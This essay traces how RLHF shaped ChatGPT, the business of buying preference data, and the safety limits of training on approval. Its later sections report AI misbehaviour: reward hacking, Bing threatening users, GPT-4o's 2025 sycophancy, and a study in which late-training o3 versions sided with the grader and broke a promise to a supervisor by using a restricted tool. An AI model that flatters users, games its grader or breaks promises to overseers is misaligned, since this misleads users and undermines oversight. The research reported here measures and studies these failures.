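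OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on the same amount of text, so compute rose in proportion to the number of parameters, and the 175-billion-parameter model used about 130 times as much as the 1.3-billion one. Davidson and colleagues estimated that supervised fine-tuning improved contractors' ratings by more than a 30-fold increase in compute would have, and that RLHF then improved them by more than a further 130-fold increase would have. Multiplying the two gives InstructGPT a total gain of more than 3,900-fold by this measure.

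They called this figure overly optimistic, because reinforcement learning had trained the model to do well on exactly this measure. They found little or no gain on many standard language tests. But on TruthfulQA and two summarization tests, they put the gain at more than 130, because the smallest InstructGPT model beat the largest GPT-3.

Those three results are weak evidence about RLHF in particular. In the scores published by Ouyang and colleagues, the smallest supervised model also narrowly beat the largest GPT-3 on all three tests. The scores for the two summarization tests are all identical, which suggests a copying error. On TruthfulQA, a larger GPT-3 was not reliably more truthful. With the same prompt, the smallest version gave true answers 31% of the time and the largest 28%. When extra compute hardly improves a score, even a small improvement from another source looks equivalent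 to a huge amount of compute.

The comparison is more useful for a company deciding what to spend money on next. OpenAI could please its customers much more cheaply by collecting demonstrations and rankings than by training a model 100 times larger. But a customer who needed knowledge GPT-3 lacked would still have needed a better pretrained model.

### The models that OpenAI sold before ChatGPT

The InstructGPT paper describes RLHF, but OpenAI used a different method for most of the instruction-following models it sold before ChatGPT. The version it offered developers in early 2021 was trained only on demonstrations. When OpenAI made InstructGPT the default in January 2022, it said in a footnote that the models on sale were trained with a "slightly different" method from the one in the paper.

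OpenAI later called this method FeedME, short for "feedback made easy". Contractors rated the models' answers from 1 to 7, and OpenAI trained the next model to imitate the answers that received a 7, along with answers written by people. FeedME uses human judgements but has no reward model, and the new model learns nothing from the lower-rated answers.

Text-davinci-002, which OpenAI sold for most of 2022, was a FeedME model. OpenAI trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with a reward model and PPO, and released it a few days before ChatGPT. Because both models belonged to the newer GPT-3.5 series, many people treated comparisons between them as a test of what RLHF added.

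Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, tested text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 on nine kinds of language task using 21 datasets. They found that text-davinci-003 did about as well as text-davinci-002 on most tasks and worse on some. For example, in judging whether a laptop review was positive or negative about a particular feature, text-davinci-002 was right 86% of the time and text-davinci-003 84%. The model that both started from, code-davinci-002, scored 93%, but on only 100 examples.

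The tests by Ye and colleagues score whether a label is correct, not how clear or helpful an explanation is. They are good evidence that RLHF did not make the model much better at understanding language, but weak evidence about what people would pay for. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano cited direct comparisons of the two models that suggested a real but modest improvement. Another commenter had tried to hold conversations with text-davinci-002 and was unimpressed, but noticed a clear difference the day ChatGPT came out. That comparison was between a general-purpose model and one adapted to conversation, and the commenter thought poor prompting might partly explain the earlier results.

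Even a perfect comparison of text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 would not isolate the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI may have changed other things between them. According to a Chinese copy of OpenAI's old model guide on cfanz.cn, OpenAI usually trained each model on the best data available at the time, and trained FeedME models on the best answers from all its models. If some of those answers came from a model trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002, as a FeedME model, had already gained part of the benefit by imitation. The difference between the two models would then understate RLHF's contribution.

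The GPT-3.5 series also suggests that pretraining, as well as RLHF, was an important difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. OpenAI had pretrained the newer models on a mixture of text and computer code, though developers who used text-davinci-002 did not at first know that it was no longer a version of GPT-3. People who tried ChatGPT in December 2022 were therefore also seeing two years of progress in pretraining, much of it for the first time.

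### The trouble with Bing

A company that opens a chatbot to the public has to worry about its worst answers as well as its average ones, because a single threatening reply can become a news story. Bad answers matter less to someone who asks for five advertising slogans and can ignore four of them. Average quality may therefore be the wrong thing to measure, and one commenter on Christiano's post guessed that RLHF helped most with the worst answers.

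Microsoft's Bing chatbot, launched in February 2023, seemed to have been trained without RLHF. It argued with users, threatened some of them, and became more hostile and repetitive when pressed. Habryka concluded that a chatbot trained without RLHF was not commercially viable.

It is uncertain whether Microsoft really did without RLHF. Habryka relied on a guess that Gwern, an independent writer, made in the LessWrong discussion *bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*. Gwern argued that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned an early GPT-4 on sample conversations. Gwern's evidence was that Microsoft's description of its safety work did not mention RLHF, that the chatbot repeated itself like an untuned model, and that Microsoft had had little time since ChatGPT's success. Microsoft later confirmed that the chatbot used GPT-4, as Gwern had guessed, but this did not settle how Microsoft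 had trained it. Gwern also cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft the system needed more training, but that could have meant better supervised fine-tuning rather than RLHF.

A column in Communications of the ACM discussed other explanations. Microsoft might have switched off a filter to learn what could go wrong, or found it too annoying for a search engine. It might have expected written instructions to control the model. The column also suggested that Microsoft might have tried to use RLHF from an older model on a newer one and found it did not work.

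Even if Gwern was right, Bing differed from ChatGPT in too many ways for a fair test. It had a more capable pretrained model and could search the web during a conversation, so it could find articles and posts about its own strange behaviour and continue behaving that way. Another commenter on Christiano's post thought Microsoft had simply done the supervised fine-tuning badly, and pointed out that text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA did not repeat themselves in the same way, although neither had RLHF.

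A Microsoft manager quoted in the LessWrong discussion said the chatbot had run for about a year in several markets, mainly India and Indonesia, without complaints of this type. This shows that a company may learn little about a chatbot's worst behaviour until many people try to provoke it. It does not show that the 2023 version was safe, because earlier versions had used a different model. Bing is evidence that poor post-training can badly embarrass a company, but it does not establish that only RLHF could have prevented the embarrassment.

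### A free website and a surprised public

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT had reached a million users within five days of its launch. Reuters reported on 1 February 2023 that analysts at the bank UBS estimated ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January, two months after launch. TikTok had taken about nine months to reach that number.

OpenAI's earlier models had attracted far less attention, even though text-davinci-002 could follow instructions and was available for most of 2022. To use it, people had to sign up for a developer service and, after a free trial, pay for the text they generated. ChatGPT was free, took earlier messages into account and looked like an ordinary messaging app. Several people in the discussion of Christiano's post thought these differences explained most of its success. One of them expected that a chatbot built with imitation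 learning and clever prompting would have impressed a journalist or an investor just as much.

But the website and the training may have depended on each other. A good interface exposes more people to a model's faults as well as its abilities, and OpenAI could hardly have kept a free chatbot open to millions of people if it often insulted them or strayed off topic. So the earlier models' lack of popularity is strong evidence that the interface mattered, but weaker evidence that the same interface would have worked with any of them.

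To settle how much human feedback added to ChatGPT's value, OpenAI would have had to release text-davinci-002 on the same free website, with good conversational training but no reward model. Nobody has run that experiment. The closest public evidence came a few months after ChatGPT's release, when researchers tried to build chatbots from small sets of good examples.

### Whether a thousand good examples are enough

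In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues, mostly at Meta, fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Human judges rated its answers at least as good as text-davinci-003's in 65% of cases and GPT-4's in 43%. Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. OpenAI had made a similar point when it wrote of unlocking abilities GPT-3 already had.

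Models also seemed to need few examples to learn conversation. With no conversations in its training data, LIMA gave excellent replies in 45% of the turns tested. After researchers added 30 conversations, the share rose to 76%.

These results support Christiano's view that imitation could have produced a good chatbot. They do not show that RLHF adds nothing, since LIMA and text-davinci-003 came from different pretrained models and Zhou and colleagues did not train a version of LIMA with RLHF. LIMA was also less dependable with dangerous requests, responding safely to 80% of a small set of sensitive prompts. That rate would be too low for a product with 100 million users.

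Later work showed that style can mislead judges. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained smaller models to copy ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers often rated the copies as highly as ChatGPT, but more careful tests showed that they had learned its confident style and little of its factual accuracy. Davidson and colleagues cite this work as a reason to expect models trained this way to improve mainly on the kinds of task their examples cover.

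Another reply, *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) by Raghavendra and colleagues, found that models kept improving at mathematics, coding and other tasks as the researchers added fine-tuning examples, well after the models' style had stopped changing. A thousand examples may therefore be enough for a pleasant chatbot but not for one that does difficult work. This weakens LIMA's broader claim but gives little support for the value of RLHF, because the extra gains came from imitating more examples.

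### What preference training adds now

The models in these early disputes are obsolete, and developers have since added verifiable rewards. The Allen Institute for AI published scores for its Tülu 3 models after each stage of post-training, which show what training on preferences still contributed. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter version.

| Test | After imitation | After preference training | After verifiable rewards |
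|---|---|---|---|
| Answers an AI judge preferred to a reference model's (AlpacaEval 2) | 12.4% | 33.5% | 34.5% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.2% | 84.3% | 87.6% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 31.5% | 42.0% | 43.7% |
| Average on six safety tests | 93.1% | 87.2% | 85.5% |

Preference training produced nearly all the improvement in the judge's ratings of the answers. It also improved mathematics scores more than training on verifiable rewards did, although that final stage was short and started from a model that had already improved. Safety scores fell, so preference training does not automatically make a model's worst answers rarer.

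This was DPO rather than RLHF in the narrow sense, and most of the preferences came from an AI model. Companies can evidently get much of the commercial benefit of preference training with few human judgements and without the reinforcement learning that OpenAI used in 2022.

DeepSeek's R1 relied much more heavily on verifiable rewards. In the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, DeepSeek reported results before and after the last round of reinforcement learning, which combined verifiable rewards with reward models for helpfulness and safety. The model's score rose only from 78.1% to 79.8% on a difficult mathematics competition, but from 62.1% to 87.6% on AlpacaEval 2.

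DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of that round's 1,700 steps. It found that using them for longer could lead the model to exploit the reward model's mistakes, a problem OpenAI had measured in its summarizers in 2020. The round also included other training, which may account for some of the increase in the AlpacaEval score. An AI judge chose the winners, and such judges are biased toward certain kinds of answers. Still, the pattern fits Lambert's account of current post-training, in which preferences mainly shape how the model presents its answers and handles requests that no program can grade.

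### How much credit RLHF deserves

RLHF accounted for a large part of InstructGPT's advantage over GPT-3, probably 40% to 60% as the contractors judged it, and for most of the gain in truthfulness. It cost a small fraction of what pretraining did. It may also have made ChatGPT's worst answers rarer, which would have mattered a great deal to a company releasing its model to the public. The Bing case is too unclear to show how much rarer.

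Without RLHF, OpenAI could probably still have launched a popular chatbot in late 2022, but it would have been less truthful and needed more work to keep it from embarrassing the company. OpenAI was already selling models trained to imitate good answers, and LIMA later showed that this method could turn a strong pretrained model into a decent chatbot. Habryka was right that RLHF had real commercial value, but he overstated the case when he treated it as the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, because RLHF did not give ChatGPT most of its knowledge or make it free or easy to use. Christiano was right about the interface and the pretrained model, but "nearly as well" overstates how well imitation worked in OpenAI's InstructGPT experiment, where the supervised model lost almost three comparisons in four.

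## What stayed public once RLHF made money

OpenAI had no exclusive claim to RLHF, despite its commercial value. Competitors could read its 2017 paper with DeepMind, and the InstructGPT paper described the whole method. Rivals copied it, and Arrow's theory suggests that such copying leaves an inventor earning little from a method, but OpenAI still built a large business. A laboratory needs much more than the algorithm to use RLHF well, and most of the rest was never published.

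### Who profits from an idea that is easy to copy

In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), the economist David Teece offered an explanation for why innovators often earn little from their inventions while imitators and customers do well. One of his examples is EMI, the British company that introduced the CT scanner. Hospitals needed training, support and repairs, which EMI was poorly placed to provide, and within eight years it had left the business to competitors such as General Electric.

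Teece called such things complementary assets, meaning whatever a firm needs besides an idea to profit from it. When an idea is easy to copy, the profit tends to go to whoever owns these assets. *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation*, which sets out the same framework, adds two conditions. The "appropriability regime" is how far the nature of the technology and the law let an inventor keep the profits. A "dominant design" is the version of a product that an industry settles on. Once one exists, firms compete less on design and more on production and sales, so complementary assets matter more.

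The RLHF algorithm was public, and after InstructGPT most laboratories started from the same three steps. They still needed a strong pretrained model, computing power, human comparisons of model outputs and, preferably, a stream of users. Anyone with money can rent computing power, and Anthropic, which raised about $700 million before ChatGPT came out, showed that a newcomer could assemble the rest.

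Feedback from users is harder to buy. ChatGPT has sometimes shown people two answers and asked which they prefer, and Lambert describes how Midjourney, an image generator, offers several pictures and uses people's selections to fine-tune its models. A rival can quickly copy that interface, but not its millions of users. How useful this feedback is remains less clear, because companies may use it only to compare models and not to train them.

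### What anyone can use today

The method itself is still a public good. Any laboratory can use the formulas, and free software implements them.

Labelling instructions are mostly private. OpenAI released the ones it gave InstructGPT's contractors, and Lambert still uses them as the popular example. For each new contract, the buyer and the data company agree on detailed instructions, with priorities and rules for awkward cases. Outsiders can learn how to write instructions from the InstructGPT document, but they can't learn from it what raters are now told to reward.

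The change is greatest in comparison data. OpenAI released its summary comparisons in 2020, and Anthropic released its dialogue comparisons in 2022. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Nvidia's HelpSteer collections are the largest recent public sets of human preferences. Nvidia sells the chips most laboratories train on, so it can profit when more people have training data.

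Several laboratories can train on the same data set without using it up, but its owner can keep others out. Economists call such a product a club good, like a cable television channel. Data companies often write this exclusion into their contracts, and Lambert warns that the default terms may forbid buyers to publish the data.

Published comparisons also lose value as models change. Developers want "on-policy" data, which compares answers from the model they are training or a closely related one. An old data set might mostly teach a reward model to prefer correct arithmetic to wrong arithmetic. A new model that rarely gets arithmetic wrong would learn little from it, and the reward model may be unreliable when choosing between two correct explanations. Lambert calls the need for on-policy data poorly documented, but cites one study that supports it and notes that Anthropic and Meta both used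 several rounds of RLHF for early models. If on-policy data is needed, even a freely published data set is most useful to the laboratory whose model produced the answers.

Practical know-how is harder to classify as public or private. Much of it is in Lambert's free textbook, and more spreads when employees change jobs. But raters have biases that their instructions don't mention, such as favouring answers for their first few words, their length or their agreement with the rater. A team learns to catch these by collecting data, training on it and seeing what goes wrong, and each round costs money.

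### How a laboratory buys comparisons

In Lambert's example of a smaller purchase, a contract of about $500,000, the data company delivers comparisons in weekly batches over about six weeks. The first batches are largely for calibrating the raters and the instructions, and the buyer expects to throw out more of that data than of later batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the new data should be visibly improving the model. Meta reported 14 such stages of collection for Llama 2.

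A lab must have its training and testing systems ready before the first batch of data arrives. If it can't train on the data immediately, it can't tell the data company what to change, and later batches come from a model the team no longer trusts. Lambert thinks labs have probably wasted millions of dollars on comparisons they never used in a final model.

New buyers have other disadvantages. The best data companies have limited capacity and favour customers with large budgets or famous names. Customers have to book work in high-demand fields such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead. Lambert also reports that data companies repeatedly failed to deliver what they had promised until customers threatened legal or financial action. A large company can absorb the loss of half a million dollars on a bad contract, but that sum is ten times the grant that the Future of Life Institute recommended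 for Christiano's early project.

### The companies that supply the data

Most of what is known about this industry's finances comes from press reports about private companies. *Scale AI's bigger rival Surge AI seeks up to $1 billion* (Vinn and Hu, 2025), a Reuters report, gives 2024 revenue for two of the largest firms. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese article, cites a slightly higher figure for Surge AI from a Forbes interview with its founder. The most recent figures for Mercor come from a financial document that The Information obtained and 茄子 (2026) summarized in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*.

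Two other estimates are about buyers. *AI Data Annotation Risks* (2025), a white paper from the American advocacy group ARI, cites Time for its figure on leading laboratories. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites Forbes for the figure on Chinese laboratories.

| Seller or buyer | Reported amount | What the amount covers |
|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | Revenue of over $1 billion in 2024 (Vinn and Hu), or about $1.2 billion (硅星人Pro) | Preference data and expert work |
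| Scale AI | Revenue of $870 million in 2024 (Vinn and Hu) | Data labelling of many kinds |
| Mercor | Revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026 (茄子) | Mainly expert work and testing models |
| Each leading AI laboratory | Spending of roughly $1 billion a year (ARI) | Data annotation in general |
| The six largest Chinese laboratories | Spending of about $500 million a year with American firms (EconoTimes) | Data labelling in general |

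These amounts don't separate preference comparisons from other work, so none of them is the price of RLHF. Chirag Mahapatra, a Mercor vice-president, told 硅星人Pro how the work had changed. Early workers sorted spam and marked stop signs in photographs. Later ones chose the better of several answers, as RLHF requires. Mercor then began hiring people with doctorates and medals from mathematics competitions to write solutions and set marking criteria.

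Laboratories now also buy reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises tasks and a program or marking scheme grades the result. An environment might contain a mock company's email, calendar and booking system. If the model is asked to arrange a trip, it has to find out who the traveller is meeting and avoid a scheduling clash. Some of these tasks need more than a hundred marking criteria.

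The prices also show that this is a different product from preference labels. In 2017, the labour for 5,000 comparisons of Atari clips cost about $36 at the minimum wage, or less than one cent each. Recruiters now offer up to $400 an hour to a civil rights lawyer and $170 to a physicist, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. 硅星人Pro's informants quoted 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of how a user worked through a task. The industry's rapid growth is therefore weak evidence that spending on preference labels is still growing.

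The Chinese estimate of $500 million is the least certain. Forbes got it from two data-company founders, who said it came from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Roko's Basilisk, an AI newsletter, reports that Mercor got about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese laboratories and that AfterQuery had at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers. Mercor's share is less than $50 million a year, so other firms would have to account for most of the $500 million.

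### Suppliers with a weak hold on the profits

The data companies' position is weaker than it looks, although Teece's theory might suggest that they would capture much of the profit from RLHF because they control something every laboratory wants. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, and about 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build AI models. If a few of those companies hired their own experts, Mercor would lose most of its business.

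The Information has argued that the newer data companies have no lasting defence against competitors. Researchers told the publication that Anthropic had tried many of them, on contracts worth hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. Being able to recruit lawyers and physicists is useful to a firm, but other firms can recruit them too. Surge AI is a partial exception, since its founder says it has been profitable almost from the start.

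The laboratories also worry about what a supplier might reveal. In *How Meta's $14 Billion Scale AI Investment Upended the AI Data Industry*, Perrigo (2025) reported for Time that Meta's rivals cut ties with Scale AI and went to other suppliers after Meta invested $14 billion in the company in June 2025. Their departure suggests that they did not treat their training data as a public good.

Data kept secret can still be stolen. In March 2026, a hacking group claimed to have taken four terabytes of data from Mercor and allegedly offered it to any number of buyers for $1 million. Kannegieter notes in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. It is unclear how much training data the hackers took, but Meta soon paused its work with Mercor. Kannegieter asks why anyone would invest in such data if thieves let others use it without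 paying, which is Arrow's problem applied to a data set instead of an invention.

Data companies design some data sets with one laboratory for its use alone, but they also deliberately sell others to several customers, who share the cost. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) calls on the American government to use existing law to stop sales to Chinese laboratories. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor hopes to win more Chinese customers, so a ban would restrict the data more than its sellers want.

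Private training data can benefit people who never see it. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes that Surge AI sold training environments to the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these played a major role in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. Both companies let anyone download the models. If SemiAnalysis is right, the public got models improved by private data for free, but can't repeat or check the training without that data.

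### Cheaper ways to train on preferences

While laboratories spent more on data, other researchers reduced what a small team needed to train a model on human preferences. The best-known example is direct preference optimization (DPO), which a Stanford group published six months after ChatGPT's release.

DPO removes the separate reward model by scoring each answer with the language model's own probabilities. The score is β times the logarithm of the answer's current probability divided by its probability before DPO training. At the start these probabilities are equal, so the preferred and rejected answers both score zero, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives the preferred answer a 50% chance of being chosen. If training then doubles the preferred answer's probability and halves the rejected one's, with β at 0.5, the scores differ by 0.5 × log(4), or about 0.69, and that chance rises to 67%.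 Because the same adjustment improves the prediction and changes how the model answers, developers don't need a separate reward model or a stage in which the language model writes new answers for it to score.

DPO saves computing power and a good deal of engineering, but it needs just as many comparisons. In Teece's terms, it made one complementary asset less important and left the scarcest one, the comparison data, as valuable as before.

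With AI feedback, another model replaces the paid rater and chooses the better answer. Lambert says that many teams new to RLHF skip human data and use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model. Developers can also construct pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a judge. In mathematics, they can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. To teach a model to follow instructions, they can ask it for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g", then ask again without that rule. They then use the first poem as the preferred answer to the stricter request and the second as the rejected one.

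These substitutes have drawbacks too. A team that relies on AI feedback copies the judge model's preferences, including its mistakes, and depends on whoever trained it. The owners of the best models do not always welcome this. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek of training their models on Claude's answers on a large scale. Nobody outside the leading laboratories knows how they divide their spending between human and AI preferences, so it is unclear how well AI feedback can replace human feedback for the best models.

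The public material seems good enough for most other purposes. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, released the data, code and finished models for Tülu 3, whose preference pairs came mostly from an AI judge. Tülu 3 started from Llama 3.1, which Meta had already made available to download. A university group can now get a pretrained model, a set of comparisons and a working recipe for free. It still has to pay for computing power, but that expense is modest for a model with 8 billion parameters. Arrow expected this kind of research to need support from outside the profit system, and a university and a nonprofit did supply much of it. Meta's contribution is harder to explain this way, because Meta is a for-profit company and gave away a model that was expensive to train.

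### What outside safety researchers gained and lost

From ChatGPT onwards, commercial success made companies more secretive about how they applied RLHF, though profit was not the only reason. OpenAI had already kept the GPT-3 model private in 2020, before the company had made any money from RLHF, and companies can't simply publish their users' conversations.

Researchers outside the companies can do much more than they could in 2020. Few universities could have afforded OpenAI's experiments on summaries that year. Now a small group can take an open model, train it on public preference data and study what goes wrong. It can deliberately reward flattery to test a proposed remedy, or train a model with weak judges and have stronger ones check the results, as Christiano suggested. Some of this would have happened without ChatGPT, but commercial interest in chatbots brought many more people and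 much more money to the open tools.

Outsiders can't find out why a particular commercial model behaves as it does. They can measure how much a chatbot flatters its users, and they can show with their own model that biased comparisons can cause flattery. But to establish that biased comparisons caused it in the product, they would need the company's comparisons, its instructions to raters and its records of user feedback. Without these, they must rely on what the company chooses to report.

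Outside safety researchers have gained more than they have lost in studying how preference training works in general, but they are less able than before to check the most capable systems, where a loss of control would be most dangerous. Access to the data and training records would help with those checks much more than publishing another algorithm, which would make little difference. This would be true even if companies gave access only to a few trusted researchers under a confidentiality agreement.

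## Whether training on human approval lowers the risk of losing control

Christiano started work on RLHF because he feared AI systems that pursue goals their makers never intended, while companies adopted it because it made chatbots people liked. The two aims overlap, since a model that ignores instructions is both a poor product and hard to control. But they diverge when a model can win approval in a way its developers would object to if they knew about it.

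### What RLHF did for safety

Before RLHF, developers usually had to write a reward by hand, and programs often found ways to earn it without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) credited RLHF with reducing reward hacking, because people can often recognize good behaviour they could not specify in advance.

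Models trained with RLHF also follow instructions and refuse many requests for help with crimes. Casper and colleagues pointed out that users could still get around the refusals with cleverly worded prompts, known as jailbreaks. Even perfect refusals would mostly prevent misuse, in which a person wants to do harm and needs the model's help. Following instructions matters more for loss of control, because operators need a model to stop when they tell it to, and GPT-3 did not reliably follow instructions before this kind of training.

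Reinforcement learning may also teach good behaviour that extends beyond the situations used in training. OpenAI trained models to show beneficial traits in realistic conversations. It reported that the models also behaved better on tests unlike their training, and that the improvement lasted when testers tried to undo it.

Christiano also hoped that researchers would have real failures to study. They now do, and they can compare early and late versions of a model from the same training run. All of this helps prevent a loss of control only if models also behave well when nobody is rating them.

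### Where approval and intent come apart

RLHF can go wrong at each step between what developers intend and what the model learns. Casper and colleagues sorted the known problems into faulty human judgement, faulty reward models and faulty optimization. They called a problem tractable if better practice within RLHF could largely fix it, and fundamental if developers would need another method or extra safeguards. The table gives some of their examples for human judgement.

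| Problem | Example | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Raters make careless mistakes | Payment per answer encourages them to hurry | Tractable |
| Raters cannot see everything relevant | A robot hand learned to move into their line of sight to an object instead of towards the object | Tractable |
| Some work is too hard to judge | People with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries | Fundamental |
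| Raters can be misled | A confident wrong answer wins approval | Fundamental |
| Good feedback is expensive | The same budget covers fewer long conversations than short ones | Fundamental |

Raters' random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but mistakes that most raters share do not, and training makes the model better at provoking them. Casper and colleagues wrote that RLHF rewards misleading behaviour whenever it tricks people into approving. A more capable model should be better at misleading raters, and its work should also be harder to judge.

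A reward model trained on correct ratings can still give wrong scores, for instance to answers unlike any the raters compared. Even with a correct reward, optimization can produce a model with an unintended aim, because several different aims may earn the same reward during training.

### How too much optimization makes answers worse

OpenAI's 2020 summarization models got worse when they were optimized too strongly for their reward model's scores. Tracing this decline in detail requires measuring true quality at many points in training, and asking people each time is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI therefore used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements of pairs of answers, then trained language models to get high scores from the smaller ones.

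The smaller models' scores kept rising. The large model's score, which counted as the truth, rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gain in true score fitted the formula

gain = d × (a − b × log d)

Here d is the square root of the drift from the starting model, and a and b depend on the reward model. The gain is largest at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls to zero at d = exp(a/b), which is about 2.7 times as large. Since drift is d squared, a model is no better than before training when its drift reaches about 7.4 times the amount that gives the largest gain, and further optimization makes it worse than the original.

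The experiment excluded human error by treating the large model's judgments as correct. In practice, a language model can exploit both the reward model's mistakes about what people approve of and people's own mistakes about what is good. A company that asks people to rate the answers will discover only the reward model's mistakes.

Over-optimization has outlasted the models of 2022. DeepSeek still had to guard against it when training R1, which came out in 2025.

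### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

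OpenAI trains these updates with several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, and added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

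An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer at 1.0 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.8. The honest answer leads by 0.4 on the main signal alone. If users' ratings make up 60% of the total, the flattering answer leads by 0.02 (0.72 to 0.70), even though its score on the main signal is still lower. At β = 0.1, the original reward would multiply the odds of the honest answer by about 55, while the combined reward would cut them by almost a fifth.

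OpenAI had several chances to catch the fault. The new model did well on the company's standard tests of behaviour, but none of the checks before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not yet added this work to those checks. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' response and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

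The trial was a weak safeguard because it measured much the same thing the update had trained the model to produce. If people tend to approve of flattery, asking more people whether they approve will not reveal the problem.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. Its first public explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It then promised to treat such faults as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials looked good.

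Two years earlier, Casper and colleagues had written that it was unclear how much RLHF causes sycophancy, and had warned that companies would turn to free data from users to save money, and that this data might be biased. GPT-4o is probably an example of both problems. But OpenAI described its assessment as early and did not publish experiments that separate the effect of users' ratings from that of the other changes.

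Users' approval is a commercial signal, since people return to a product they like. In this case it conflicted with the honesty that OpenAI's published rules require of its models. The company corrected the fault quickly, and the correction was easy because it still had the old model. A model that flattered users less obviously might have kept them happy and stayed in service. The equivalent failure in a system that does research or runs a company's servers would be to report what its supervisors hope to hear about its work.

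### Models that side with the grader

A model may do what its developers want because they want it or because it earns reward. As long as what they want is also what earns reward, nobody can tell from the model's behavior which reason applies. In one experiment, an AI agent earned reward for collecting a coin that always lay at the right end of a game level. It learned to run to the right rather than to look for the coin.

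*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate the two explanations. The team, from OpenAI and the AI testing group Apollo Research, studied several versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run, which was meant to make the model more capable and included no safety training. They defined reward-seeking as the degree to which a model acts on what it believes the grader rewards, where the grader is whatever scores the model's output.

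They made two copies of each version. They trained one copy on invented articles and textbooks according to which the grader rewards a compact way of writing loops in code, while OpenAI's leadership prefers the ordinary way. The documents for the other copy reversed the two preferences. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, define the measure as

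grader gap = rate of compact loops when the grader prefers them − rate when leadership prefers them

A positive gap means the model sided with the grader. The researchers put the false claims into training documents because a capable model might disbelieve them in a prompt or recognize them as a test.

The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tests, grew from early to late training. The gaps changed much less when the documents set users against leadership, or either of them against an invented European law. The training had therefore made the model more responsive to its grader specifically, rather than to authority in general.

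In another test, this one of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could then finish its task only by using that tool. The next table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
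| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure comes from about 300 trials. The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when its training documents had said that honesty is advantageous, so a developer who tested it only under that condition would have thought it trustworthy.

The researchers also checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests. The gap was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the version trained to cheat. The gap grew far less for a second model that had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

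These results come mainly from one training run at one company, and the versions of o3 had not received the safety training that OpenAI gives its products. The trend was also stronger on some tasks than on others. For a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The project compared versions from before and after training with verifiable rewards and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't always produce reward-seeking, at least in the amount and variety that Olmo received.

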